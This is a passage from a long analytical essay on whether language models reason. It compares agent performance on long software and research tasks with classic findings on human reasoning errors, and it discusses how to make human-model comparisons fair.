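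This suggests that not all failures on long tasks are random slips. Voting removed MAKER's scattered mistakes on the 20-disk puzzle, but an agent that fails the same software task six times out of six would probably fail it again, and voting among its answers would not help.

In *Line Goes Up?*, Fodor (2025) makes a stronger claim. He writes that people make errors on complex problems because of limited memory or lapses in attention, whereas language models fail "for very different reasons", because they have learned superficial rules of thumb and not the structure of the problem. A sceptic could cite the unanimous failures as support, but Fodor's evidence comes mostly from models of 2024 and earlier, and from tests much shorter than METR's, such as multiple-choice questions with reordered options. GPT-5 succeeds every time on a third of tasks that take a professional about two hours, which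 would be surprising if models had only superficial rules. Fodor can answer that a model may pass a test without using the ability the test was designed to measure. He objects that in RE-Bench, one of the sources of METR's tasks, agents could submit many slightly different solutions and keep whichever scored best.

A gap can also be much narrower than a lack of reasoning ability. An agent may fail a task every time because it doesn't know a software library, because its scaffold lacks a tool, or because it keeps misreading one line of the instructions in the same way. People can have such gaps too. A developer who sees that the failures repeat has reason to look for a cause, but can't tell from the repetition alone what it is.

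### What a large project adds

Suppose an online shop asks a programmer for a button that lets customers cancel their orders. The shop doesn't mention that shipped orders can't be cancelled, that the goods have to go back into stock, or that the customer needs a refund. A programmer who has worked there for a year knows these things or knows whom to ask.

The button also has to fit the rest of the program. If the shop records refunds in one place and the new code records them in another, the mismatch won't show until the accountant adds up the month's refunds. The work may take several sessions, so the programmer has to remember what she decided in earlier ones and why. Finally, she has to notice that a customer who presses the button twice gets two refunds, even though every test passes.

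METR deliberately left much of this out of its tasks. To make the comparison between agents and people fair, each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite criterion of success. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than only by an automatic test. Kwa and colleagues read the records of dozens of failed attempts and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. The agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback and when they had to look for information.

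Design is harder to test than correctness. *Can AI models reason like a human?*, a blog post from January 2025, says that a model can outscore people on a software benchmark without the decision-making ability and sense of architecture that a competent engineer needs. A benchmark that only runs the finished code doesn't distinguish a coherent program from a disorganized one that works, but the next person to change the program will quickly notice the difference.

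A model can carry a plan from one session to the next only as notes in the scaffold. It has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, which takes some judgment.

Noticing one's own errors may be the most important of these demands, since it determines whether mistakes accumulate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's earlier errors made later ones more likely, even though the experimenters supplied the knowledge and the plan. This happened in models without reasoning traces, while Qwen3 with a trace stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. Asking a model to recheck its answer isn't a reliable remedy, because it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A failing test is more useful because it shows that something is wrong and often where.

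### Half a million lines, and an afternoon's work

Agents have nonetheless finished some very large projects. In one case, they ported Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. To read that many lines in 11 days, an engineer working eight hours a day would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

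The port is hard to explain as a run of luck. With even one uncorrected fatal mistake per 10,000 lines on average, the chance of getting through half a million lines would be practically zero. Something in the system, whether the model, the tests or the engineer, was finding and repairing mistakes. The model is also unlikely to have recalled the new version, since it did not exist before.

But a port avoids the hardest demands of a large project. The old program defines what the new one should do, even in cases nobody would think to specify. It also provides a coherent design and preserves this information between sessions. Anyone unsure about a piece of the new code can run both versions and compare them. So the port is good evidence that models can complete a very long task under constant checking, but weak evidence that they could have designed Bun.

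Models look less impressive in everyday work at the companies that make them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' work.

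Some interventions supply a fact that the agent had no way of knowing, such as "use the March data, not the April data." A human assistant would have needed that fact too. Others supply a piece of reasoning, such as "your comparison is meaningless because the two groups differ." The count does not separate the two kinds, so it shows that the agents could not have worked unattended, but not that they lacked the ability to reason.

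OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

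These figures follow the same pattern as METR's. The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so with a constant failure rate the October figure would fall from 46% to 21%, but it falls only to 35%. The differences between kinds of work suggest a reason. As in the example of easy and hard tasks, the model fails the hard tasks in a mixed collection early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy ones and the failure rate drops.

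OpenAI's numbers are its own estimates about its own products. The Rundown AI notes that the charts in the September report leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. However, some of the requests were probably ambiguous or impossible to fulfil, and no agent could have succeeded at those.

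Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, allows for such requests and estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. These lengths are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than those he extrapolates from METR's results for the newest models. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while Naam says that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A factor of ten would still leave a large gap, of three or four times, and messy requests and unstated requirements are the obvious candidates to explain it.

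### When the test is wrong

Some repeated failures are not caused by the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. For a time the benchmark was the standard measure of coding ability, and companies quoted their scores with each new model.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentions. A model that could repair every fault might therefore have scored 84%, and a critic might have taken the missing 16% as a sign of what models cannot do.

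Such problems would look like gaps in the model's ability, because a correct answer fails every time. In these rare cases, the first premise of the argument from failure is false, since the model did not fail the task. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes some of the successes doubtful too. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability.

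### How people finish such projects

The professionals whom METR timed worked alone and without prior context, and they failed about half of their attempts at tasks an hour and a half long. Some may have given up or run out of patience. Nobody would infer from this that they can't reason, or expect one of them to write a program the size of Bun without help.

People finish large programs by arranging the work so that individual mistakes don't matter much. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, recommended in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a project spend a third of its time on planning, a sixth on writing the code and half on testing. He assumed that competent programmers would make many errors. He also thought that a few people should be responsible for the whole design, because a program with one consistent set of ideas is easier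 to use than one that combines many good but separate ideas.

Modern teams record every change so they can undo it, and usually have a second programmer read new code before it goes in. They write down decisions because people forget or leave. If a human team gets credit for a program that no member could have written alone, it seems unfair to deny a model credit because it used tests and notes. A fair comparison has to give the person and the model similar help.

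People and agents still differ in where the help comes from. People invented testing and code review after seeing their own projects fail, and a good engineer who joins a project without tests will start writing some. Agents mostly work within arrangements people have made for them. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, which is a hint that models are worse at deciding how to check work than at doing it, though designing a test of an AI system is harder than testing a cancellation button.

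### Which reading the findings favour

The port of Bun and the way newer agents change course after a failed attempt are both hard to explain by recall alone. GPT-5 also sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same tasks, which is easier to explain if it has an ability but uses it unreliably than if it lacks the ability. The growth of the time horizons is weaker evidence, because a system that memorized more and more typical software would improve too.

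The sceptical reading explains the results on open-ended work better. Agents fail some tasks every time, do much worse at some kinds of research work than others, and get their weakest results where nobody has written down what counts as success. This pattern fits a system that can reason through a problem once someone has set it up, but often can't set it up itself. Random slips would not produce this pattern, and neither would a general inability to reason, which should also show up in well-specified tasks.

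An experiment could separate these explanations better than more horizon curves can. Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths, which would show whether agents fail because the work is longer or because long tasks tend to contain something they cannot do. A tester could then supply one missing fact at the point where an agent always fails. If the agent finishes the remaining hours without further help, it failed because it lacked that fact. If it also has to be told the next step and the one after that, the sceptic's explanation is better.

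## Human reasoning errors and what follows from them

People also fail at short problems, including some that need only one logical step. Psychologists have measured these failures since the 1960s. Defenders of language models often cite them to argue that if failing a puzzle shows that a model does not reason, similar failures should show that people do not reason either. The strength of this argument depends on what people get wrong and why.

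### Four cards and a rule

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a test now called the Wason selection task. The experimenter lays out four cards that show D, F, 3 and 7. A card that shows a letter has a number on its back, and a card that shows a number has a letter on its back. The participant is given the rule "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other" and has to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether it holds for these four.

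The answer is D and 7. Nearly everyone sees that the D needs checking. The 7 also needs checking, because a D on its back would break the rule. The 3 doesn't need checking, because the rule allows any letter on the back of a 3.

Only five of the 128 students in Wason's early tests got the answer right. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, a review of problems that most people get wrong, reports that 46% chose the equivalent of D and 3, and 33% the equivalent of D alone. Even after turning over the equivalent of the 7 and finding the forbidden letter, some students claimed that they hadn't needed to choose that card.

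Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments of three kinds. Abstract versions use letters and numbers. Everyday versions use rules about familiar matters, such as how someone travels to a certain city. In the third kind, participants look for people who may be breaking a rule, such as "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Most people correctly choose to turn the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

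| Version | D only | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (104 experiments) | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday (44 experiments) | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Rule-breaking (80 experiments) | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

The columns give the abstract cards and their equivalents in the other versions. The percentages leave out people who chose any other combination, so the true success rates are lower.

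The beer version is easier partly because its participants take the rule for granted and look for people breaking it, whereas Wason's participants had to find out whether the rule was true. The everyday versions are a better test of the effect of familiarity alone, and there the gain is only ten percentage points. Mathematical training helps, but research cited in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

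### Believable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Here are two examples from Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015):

- No cigarettes are cheap, but some addictive things are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap, but some cigarettes are. So some cigarettes are not addictive.

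Two syllogisms can be valid and have the same form even though one conclusion is easy to believe and the other is not. People are more likely to accept the believable one, an effect psychologists call belief bias. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard reported that 92% of participants accepted believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 46% accepted it if it followed and 8% if it did not.

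So the participants paid attention to logic, but mostly when they did not believe the conclusion. One explanation, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* calls selective scrutiny, is that people accept a believable conclusion without much thought and examine the argument only when the conclusion seems wrong.

In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, participants judged whether "all roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers fade" and "all roses fade." It doesn't, since curtains fade too and are not flowers. Only 4% of 50 untrained participants and 10% of 80 trained ones answered correctly.

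### Long mechanical work

Long calculations by hand are closer to the Tower of Hanoi, since the procedure is known and the difficulty is in carrying it out. In 1873 William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published the first 707 decimal places of π after working them out by hand over many years. He had made a mistake that affected the 528th place and all those after it, just as an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi spoils the moves that follow. Nobody noticed until D. F. Ferguson found the mistake in the 1940s.

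People make mistakes even when copying text. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), more than 168,000 volunteers copied sentences on a keyboard, and a little over 1% of the characters were still wrong after any corrections. At an error rate of 1%, someone copying 255 characters would have about an 8% chance of getting them all right. The volunteers were typing quickly and had little reason to proofread, so a careful clerk would do better. But the volunteers' error rate is several times higher than the 0.06% to 0.23% per move that Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the disk puzzle imply.

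### Do the errors show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment on reasoning could show people to be irrational. He held that philosophers find the standards of good reasoning by collecting ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences and working these into a consistent system. Psychologists describing people's underlying ability to reason have to work from the same intuitions. He concluded that this ability can't conflict with the standards, just as English speakers as a group can't be wrong about English grammar.

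On this view, a wrong answer in the laboratory must have some other cause. The task may create an illusion, the participant may never have learned the relevant mathematics, or the experimenter may have applied the wrong standard.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater later defended Wason's participants in the last of these ways. Suppose someone wants to know whether all ravens are black. There are too many non-black things to check whether any of them is a raven, so it makes more sense to look at ravens and at black things. Choosing D and 3 is sensible for the same reason if Ds and 3s are rare. But Wason asked only about the four cards on the table, so this defence works only if participants carried over a habit that suits larger collections. Another defence is that they understood the rule as "D if and only if 3", but then they should have turned over all four cards, since any of them could break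 the rule.

Critics of Cohen replied that intuitions can be systematically wrong. Many people feel that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after a run of reds. If enough people still felt this after thinking it over, Cohen's method would seem to make that intuition a standard of good reasoning. Wason's participants who refused to be corrected raise a similar problem. But they presumably accepted that a D with a 7 on its back breaks the rule, so Cohen could say that they only needed to apply an intuition they already had.

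In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on others, and also scored higher on tests of general ability. Many of the errors therefore have a stable cause, since if they were random slips, someone who got one problem wrong would be no more likely to get another wrong. The finding also makes it harder to claim that experimenters have been marking good answers as wrong, because the most able students tend to choose the answers that the experimenters consider right. Similarly, when a software agent fails one task six times out of six, the repetition suggests a gap in its abilities.

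A person whose reasoning has gaps can still reason a great deal. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked how much reasoning is necessary. An ideally rational person would draw every sound inference from her beliefs and remove every contradiction, which nobody could do. Checking whether n independent statements are consistent by listing every combination of true and false means examining up to 2ⁿ combinations. Cherniak calculated that with 138 statements, a computer checking each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe.

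Cherniak therefore required only that a person draw some of the sound inferences that would help her get what she wants. On this view, she can miss many of them and still be rational, but if she draws none, she has no real beliefs. The condition's weakness is that it doesn't specify how many inferences are enough, or which ones. It also applies only to beings with beliefs and desires. If a model has neither, it can't meet the condition by drawing some sound inferences.

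### The argument from human error

Defenders of language models use these findings in an argument that has roughly this form:

1. People fail at tasks like those that models fail at.
2. People can reason all the same.
3. The same standard should apply to both. If a kind of failure is compatible with reasoning in people, it is compatible with reasoning in models, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
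4. Therefore, these failures do not show that models cannot reason.

A researcher who had repeated part of the Apple study used himself as a counterexample to the assumption that anything able to reason would have succeeded at the task. He wrote that he almost certainly could not list the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake and would write a program instead, as the models do. He said that by the study's logic, he too would lack general reasoning.

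In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus calls this the weakness in the Apple paper and accepts that many people make mistakes with eight disks. He also says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle. That is probably true of a child with a wooden set and a few disks, who can see where every disk is after each move. Writing out the 255 moves for eight disks from memory would be much harder for the child.

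### Errors that no person would make

The first premise doesn't hold for every failure. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models up to early 2025, describes a sliding puzzle with six named tiles on a board of nine squares. According to its trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had checked its solution several times. But at the seventh move, the tile called Snake moved left into an occupied square, and its stated destination was the square it was already on. Snake was missing from the next diagram. The essay also quotes a player who repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy in a single conversation, while encouraging it to try something new.

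Many people feel that such mistakes are different in kind from choosing the wrong card. Marcus had made a similar point about earlier models, attributing their errors to the lack of an internal model of the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, responded in 2022 by giving Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Alexander argued that a five-year-old has every part of the mind that an adult has, but does the same things less well. He suggested that logical thought develops gradually out of simpler pattern-matching, and gave this idea close to a 50% chance of being right.

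Alexander also recalls the psychologist A. R. Luria's interviews with peasants in Uzbekistan. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man said that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander takes this to mean that abstract reasoning has to be learned. But the man might equally have been able to draw the conclusion and unwilling to vouch for it, in which case he and Luria understood the question differently.

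One child is a small sample, and similar totals don't show that she and GPT-3 made similar mistakes. The comparison does show that a person with an ordinary mind can score low on such questions. It is less relevant to the vanishing tile, because a person with the tiles in front of her could not lose one this way, although someone working in her head might. Mistakes at tic-tac-toe are harder to excuse, because the board is tiny and the whole game was in the text.

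A strange error suggests that the process behind it differs from the human one. To conclude that the process isn't reasoning, one must also assume that only a human-like process counts, which most of the definitions discussed earlier don't require. But a defender can't excuse the error by pointing to human mistakes either, because that argument works only when people fail in a similar way. A critic can still cite o1's repeated losses as evidence that it didn't understand tic-tac-toe, but has to rule out other explanations.

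### The other evidence that people reason

We judge that people reason because they explain their conclusions, notice mistakes, and solve problems nobody has shown them how to solve, not because of how they do on the selection task. Each of us also has first-hand experience of our own reasoning. A sceptic can therefore accept the second premise and say that it rests on evidence that is missing for models.

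Suppose a failure is twice as likely from a system that can't reason as from one that can. If we are 99% sure that a person can reason, seeing her fail this way should lower our confidence to about 98%. If we are undecided about a model, at 50%, the same failure should lower our confidence to 33%. We applied the same standard to both, but our confidence in the model fell further because we knew less about it beforehand.

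This is a fair correction to how people sometimes use the argument. Human error makes a model's failures weaker evidence, but not irrelevant. The sceptic's starting point of 50% is also open to dispute, because models have solved new problems and written working programs, and someone who counts these as signs of reasoning would start higher.

### Memory, reliability and process

According to Marcus, people who fail at the Tower of Hanoi often do so because they run out of memory, which shouldn't be the reason a language model with gigabytes of memory fails. If he is right, people and models differ in a relevant way on long puzzles, so the third premise fails for those puzzles.

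Those gigabytes mostly hold the network's connections, which are more like everything a person has learned than like a notepad. During a puzzle, the model's working memory is the text in its context. This gives it an advantage over someone working in her head, because a move it has written down stays as written. The fair comparison is with a person who writes her moves on paper. She doesn't have to remember them, but she can still misread the last one or lose her place. A model can make a similar mistake if it fails to pick out the right part of a long text.

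Lack of memory also doesn't explain some of the best-known human errors. In the selection task, the rule is one short sentence and all four cards are in view. In the syllogism about roses, there are only two premises to remember. People who get these problems wrong can still reason, so the argument from human error doesn't depend on excusing the errors by limited memory or anything else.

Another objection is that machines ought to do better than people. Marcus points out that cars have more stamina than we do and that calculators don't make arithmetic mistakes. People invented computers to do repetitive calculations without errors, so a machine that makes human mistakes in such work is a step backwards. He also complains that companies promise a general intelligence that will transform the world and then ask for leniency because people make mistakes too.

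That complaint is reasonable, and a bank would be right not to let a language model add up its accounts unaided. But it relies on a standard for deciding what to use a machine for, not whether the machine reasons. Hardly anyone thinks a calculator reasons, though it meets the standard perfectly, and no one would conclude that a human accountant can't reason because she fails it. Marcus is mainly concerned with whether language models will lead to general intelligence, and he could be right about that even if the argument from human error succeeds.

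Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors on the Apple study, made a different objection in a message that Marcus quotes. He said his argument was that, judging by what the models write as they think, "their process is not logical and intelligent". He pointed to the experiment in which the models did no better when given the algorithm, though they only had to follow it. He denied having argued that models aren't intelligent because they have limits and people don't.

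If this is the argument, human failures on the same puzzle don't refute it, because two systems can fail at the same point for different reasons. But the argument then needs evidence about the process. Reading the traces provides some, if they reflect how the models arrive at their answers. The experiment in which models were given the algorithm provides less than Mirzadeh suggests, since being told the right method doesn't always help people either. Lampinen and colleagues mention that Wason tried explaining to participants, with examples, that they should not assume the rule also holds in reverse, but very few then gave a completely correct answer. However, Wason's explanation still left people to work out which cards to turn, whereas the Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move.

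### What the argument leaves open

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that certain failures don't show a lack of reasoning. Many things that can't reason also fail at the disk puzzle, such as a program that prints random moves, and nobody would count that failure as something the program has in common with people.

In the selection task, Lampinen and colleagues asked participants to choose exactly two of the four cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Over all versions of the task, participants did not do significantly better than that, so a program that picked cards at random would have matched their score without any reasoning.

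However, people chose the two cards named in the rule much more often than chance would predict, and those who took longer were right more often. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did better than chance when the rule was realistic. We can learn more about how people reach their answers from these patterns than from the total score, so it is worth checking whether models show them too.

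### Whether models make the same mistakes

Lampinen and colleagues compared people with several models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They gave both groups the same new problems, written so that the models could not have seen them in training. Some were very simple, such as choosing how to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The others were syllogisms and selection tasks.

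Both people and models did well on the simple problems. On the syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. In both sets, problems that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models, even within the same category. The models were also less confident about problems that took people longer to answer.

In the selection task, most of the models did better with realistic rules, as people usually do, but they made different mistakes. They chose the equivalent of D and 3 less often than people did, and more often chose a card that has no bearing on the rule, such as the F. Some of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers, and the errors looked more human under another scoring method. A strong model that wrote out its steps first could be fairly accurate even with arbitrary or nonsensical rules.

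These results undermine critics' frequent argument that a system can't really be reasoning if its answers depend on the subject matter, because logic applies to any subject. By that standard, someone who can find the underage drinker but not the 7 isn't reasoning either. Jiang and Zhai found that accuracy changed when they replaced "in front of" with other words. This doesn't prove that a model doesn't reason, though it may show that the model lacks a fully general rule, as most people seem to.

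It is harder to decide whether shared errors are evidence that models do reason. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may have copied the errors from the people who wrote their training text. Or people and models may have separately come to rely on what is believable because doing so usually works. Most statements people meet are true, and most sentences a model has to predict are believable. If the first explanation is right, a system could have human biases without anything like human reasoning producing them.

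Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) found less resemblance in a more recent experiment. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, they tested 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The questions were about what people take "if" sentences to imply in conversation.

In one example, Mary said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. The lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got €50. On average, people gave the expected answer, "no", more than 88% of the time, because they took Mary to mean that Paul would be paid only for mowing. In another example, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John is not hungry, and the question is whether there is pizza in the oven. The expected answer is "yes", since the pizza doesn't depend on John's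 appetite, and 57% of people's answers were "yes".

The models mostly followed one of two patterns. Twelve, including GPT-5, kept to the literal meaning of "if" and did not draw the conversational inferences. Eight others treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3, one of these eight, gave the expected answer to 97% of the questions like the lawn example but only 17% of those like the pizza example. Reasoning models did no better overall than the other models.

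Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well but do not yet reason like people. However, "accuracy" in the study means giving the answer that a person is expected to give. Mary's promise leaves open whether Paul got €50 for something else, so a model that says this is logically correct but scores zero. The usual human answer is a fallacy in formal logic, but it is usually the better one in conversation, since Mary would hardly have mentioned the lawn if Paul were going to get the money anyway. GPT-5's low score is therefore evidence that it interprets such sentences differently from most people, but only weak evidence about whether it can reason from them.

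## Making comparisons between people and models fair

Morosi and colleagues compared language models with 313 people, selected from the 364 native speakers they recruited. They excluded anyone who reported a language disorder, had seen a speech therapist or identified as neurodivergent, and anyone who missed more than three of nine filler questions. This is a sensible way to study how attentive speakers understand "if", but it probably raises the human average. The 25 models ranged from GPT-5 to Falcon 7B, a much smaller and older system, so their average depends heavily on which models were included. Every comparison between people and models involves choices like these, and some can reverse the result.

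### Which people

A researcher can compare a model with the average person, with an expert, or with the best result in a group. *Language models and psychological sciences* argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone building an assistant wants no errors, so an ideal expert is a good standard. Someone who wants a model of human thought should compare it with ordinary people, whose errors may be as informative as their successes. Ordinary people also make more errors than researchers tend to assume. The paper cites one finding that about a fifth of them think 400 is more even than 798.

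Experts are the wrong comparison for deciding whether a model reasons at all, because ordinary people reason too. METR's professionals are a good reference for how much work an agent can do, but a model could fall far short of them and still reason.

Some tests that claim to measure human-like thinking involve no people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions from each of nine such tests and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is "unsupportive", but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

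A model with a perfect score on these tests would therefore disagree with people on about three answers in ten. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance (scoring as well as people do) from human-like performance (making similar errors and having similar doubts). They deliberately chose subjective matters such as humour and morality. People would probably agree more with the answers to a logic test.

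### Practice before the test

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". The first pair is nested inside the second, and many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They stopped each sentence before a verb and checked whether the model gave the right form ("holds") a higher probability than the wrong one ("hold").

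The models almost always favoured the right form of the inner verb when the sentence did not include the words "near the cabinets". When it did, and the nouns on both sides of "man" were plural, they favoured the wrong form more than half the time. People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance. The people were tested on Italian sentences and the models on English ones.

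Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models saw the test sentences without any of these. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), he put several example sentences before each test sentence and gave them to Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind. Chinchilla then did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Millière and Rathkopf add that this held for sentences nested more deeply than any people had been tested on. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that, even after their training, people performed close to chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

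Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. But size alone doesn't explain it either, because GPT-3, which is larger still, also failed to beat chance without examples. A few sentences seem too few to have taught Chinchilla grammar it lacked, and if they did, practice may have taught the people grammar too, since they also improved with it. Lampinen's result removes the contrast in the original study's title, since neither people nor models did well on the hardest sentences without preparation.

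### The same question for both sides

A similar dispute appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models did little better than chance and said "yes" too often.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar, because the model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with another that differed only in the feature under test, and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. The models were right almost every time, except on sentences with several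 clauses nested inside one another. People had judged those sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also found that the original study had let models answer freely, while people had to press one of two keys. They repeated the test, giving the models the exact instructions that people had seen. Two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

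Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that this holds models to a different standard. People had judged one sentence at a time, and nobody had shown them pairs. So they looked for a single cut-off that would separate good sentences from bad ones by their surprisal, which is

surprisal = −log P(sentence)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. Even the best cut-off classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as in the original study.

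This reanalysis seems too harsh. Every word adds surprisal, and rare words add more, so a long correct sentence can easily have a higher value than a short incorrect one. Comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels most of this effect. But Leivada and colleagues are right that the pairs have no human counterpart, so success on them shows that a model is sensitive to grammar but not how it compares with people. Giving people and models identical instructions allows a better comparison, and the result depends on the model. The scoring of that test is also open to some doubt. One model was supposed to reply with the letter C for "correct" but instead completed the sentence with "John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a right answer.

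The official answers can also mark people wrong when they may not be. In the original study, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had classified as ungrammatical. Counting this as a human error assumes that the researchers know the participants' language better than the participants themselves do.

A related disagreement shows how much the chance to reread matters. Leivada, Marcus and others reported in 2024 that people understood short puzzles about who did what to whom better than any model they tested. In one puzzle, Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses both of them, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the puzzles to 120 new participants, only half of whom could reread the statements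 while answering.

People who could reread were right 85% of the time and beat all the models in the original study. People who could not reread were right 73% of the time, behind two of those models, GPT-4 and Falcon-180B. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the condition without rereading because people normally hear a sentence only once. Allowing rereading seems fairer for deciding who solves the puzzles better, because a model has the whole text in its context. The choice does not matter for GPT-5, the newest model they tried, because it outperformed both groups.

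They also asked 350 people to check how the original researchers had scored 840 longer answers from models. For 245 of them, at least 80% of the checkers disagreed with the score, and the researchers had marked 191 of those answers as wrong.

### What "human level" means on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

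The human scores on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *H-ARC* (2024) tested ordinary online participants on the public tasks. For 98.8% of those tasks, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the task solved it. This shows that nearly all the tasks are within human reach, but not that any one person could solve them all.

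For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public in a conference room. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. Between two and ten people tried each task, and a task went into the evaluation sets only if at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve 100% of the evaluation tasks by construction.

The condition is easy to meet. Suppose each person has only a 30% chance of solving a task. If ten people try it independently, at least two will succeed about 85% of the time. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies that reports the same kind of figure, at least two people solved 96% of the tasks, but the average score was 69%. On a task about Kepler's second law, which describes how planets move, only one participant in six knew the law and found the answer.

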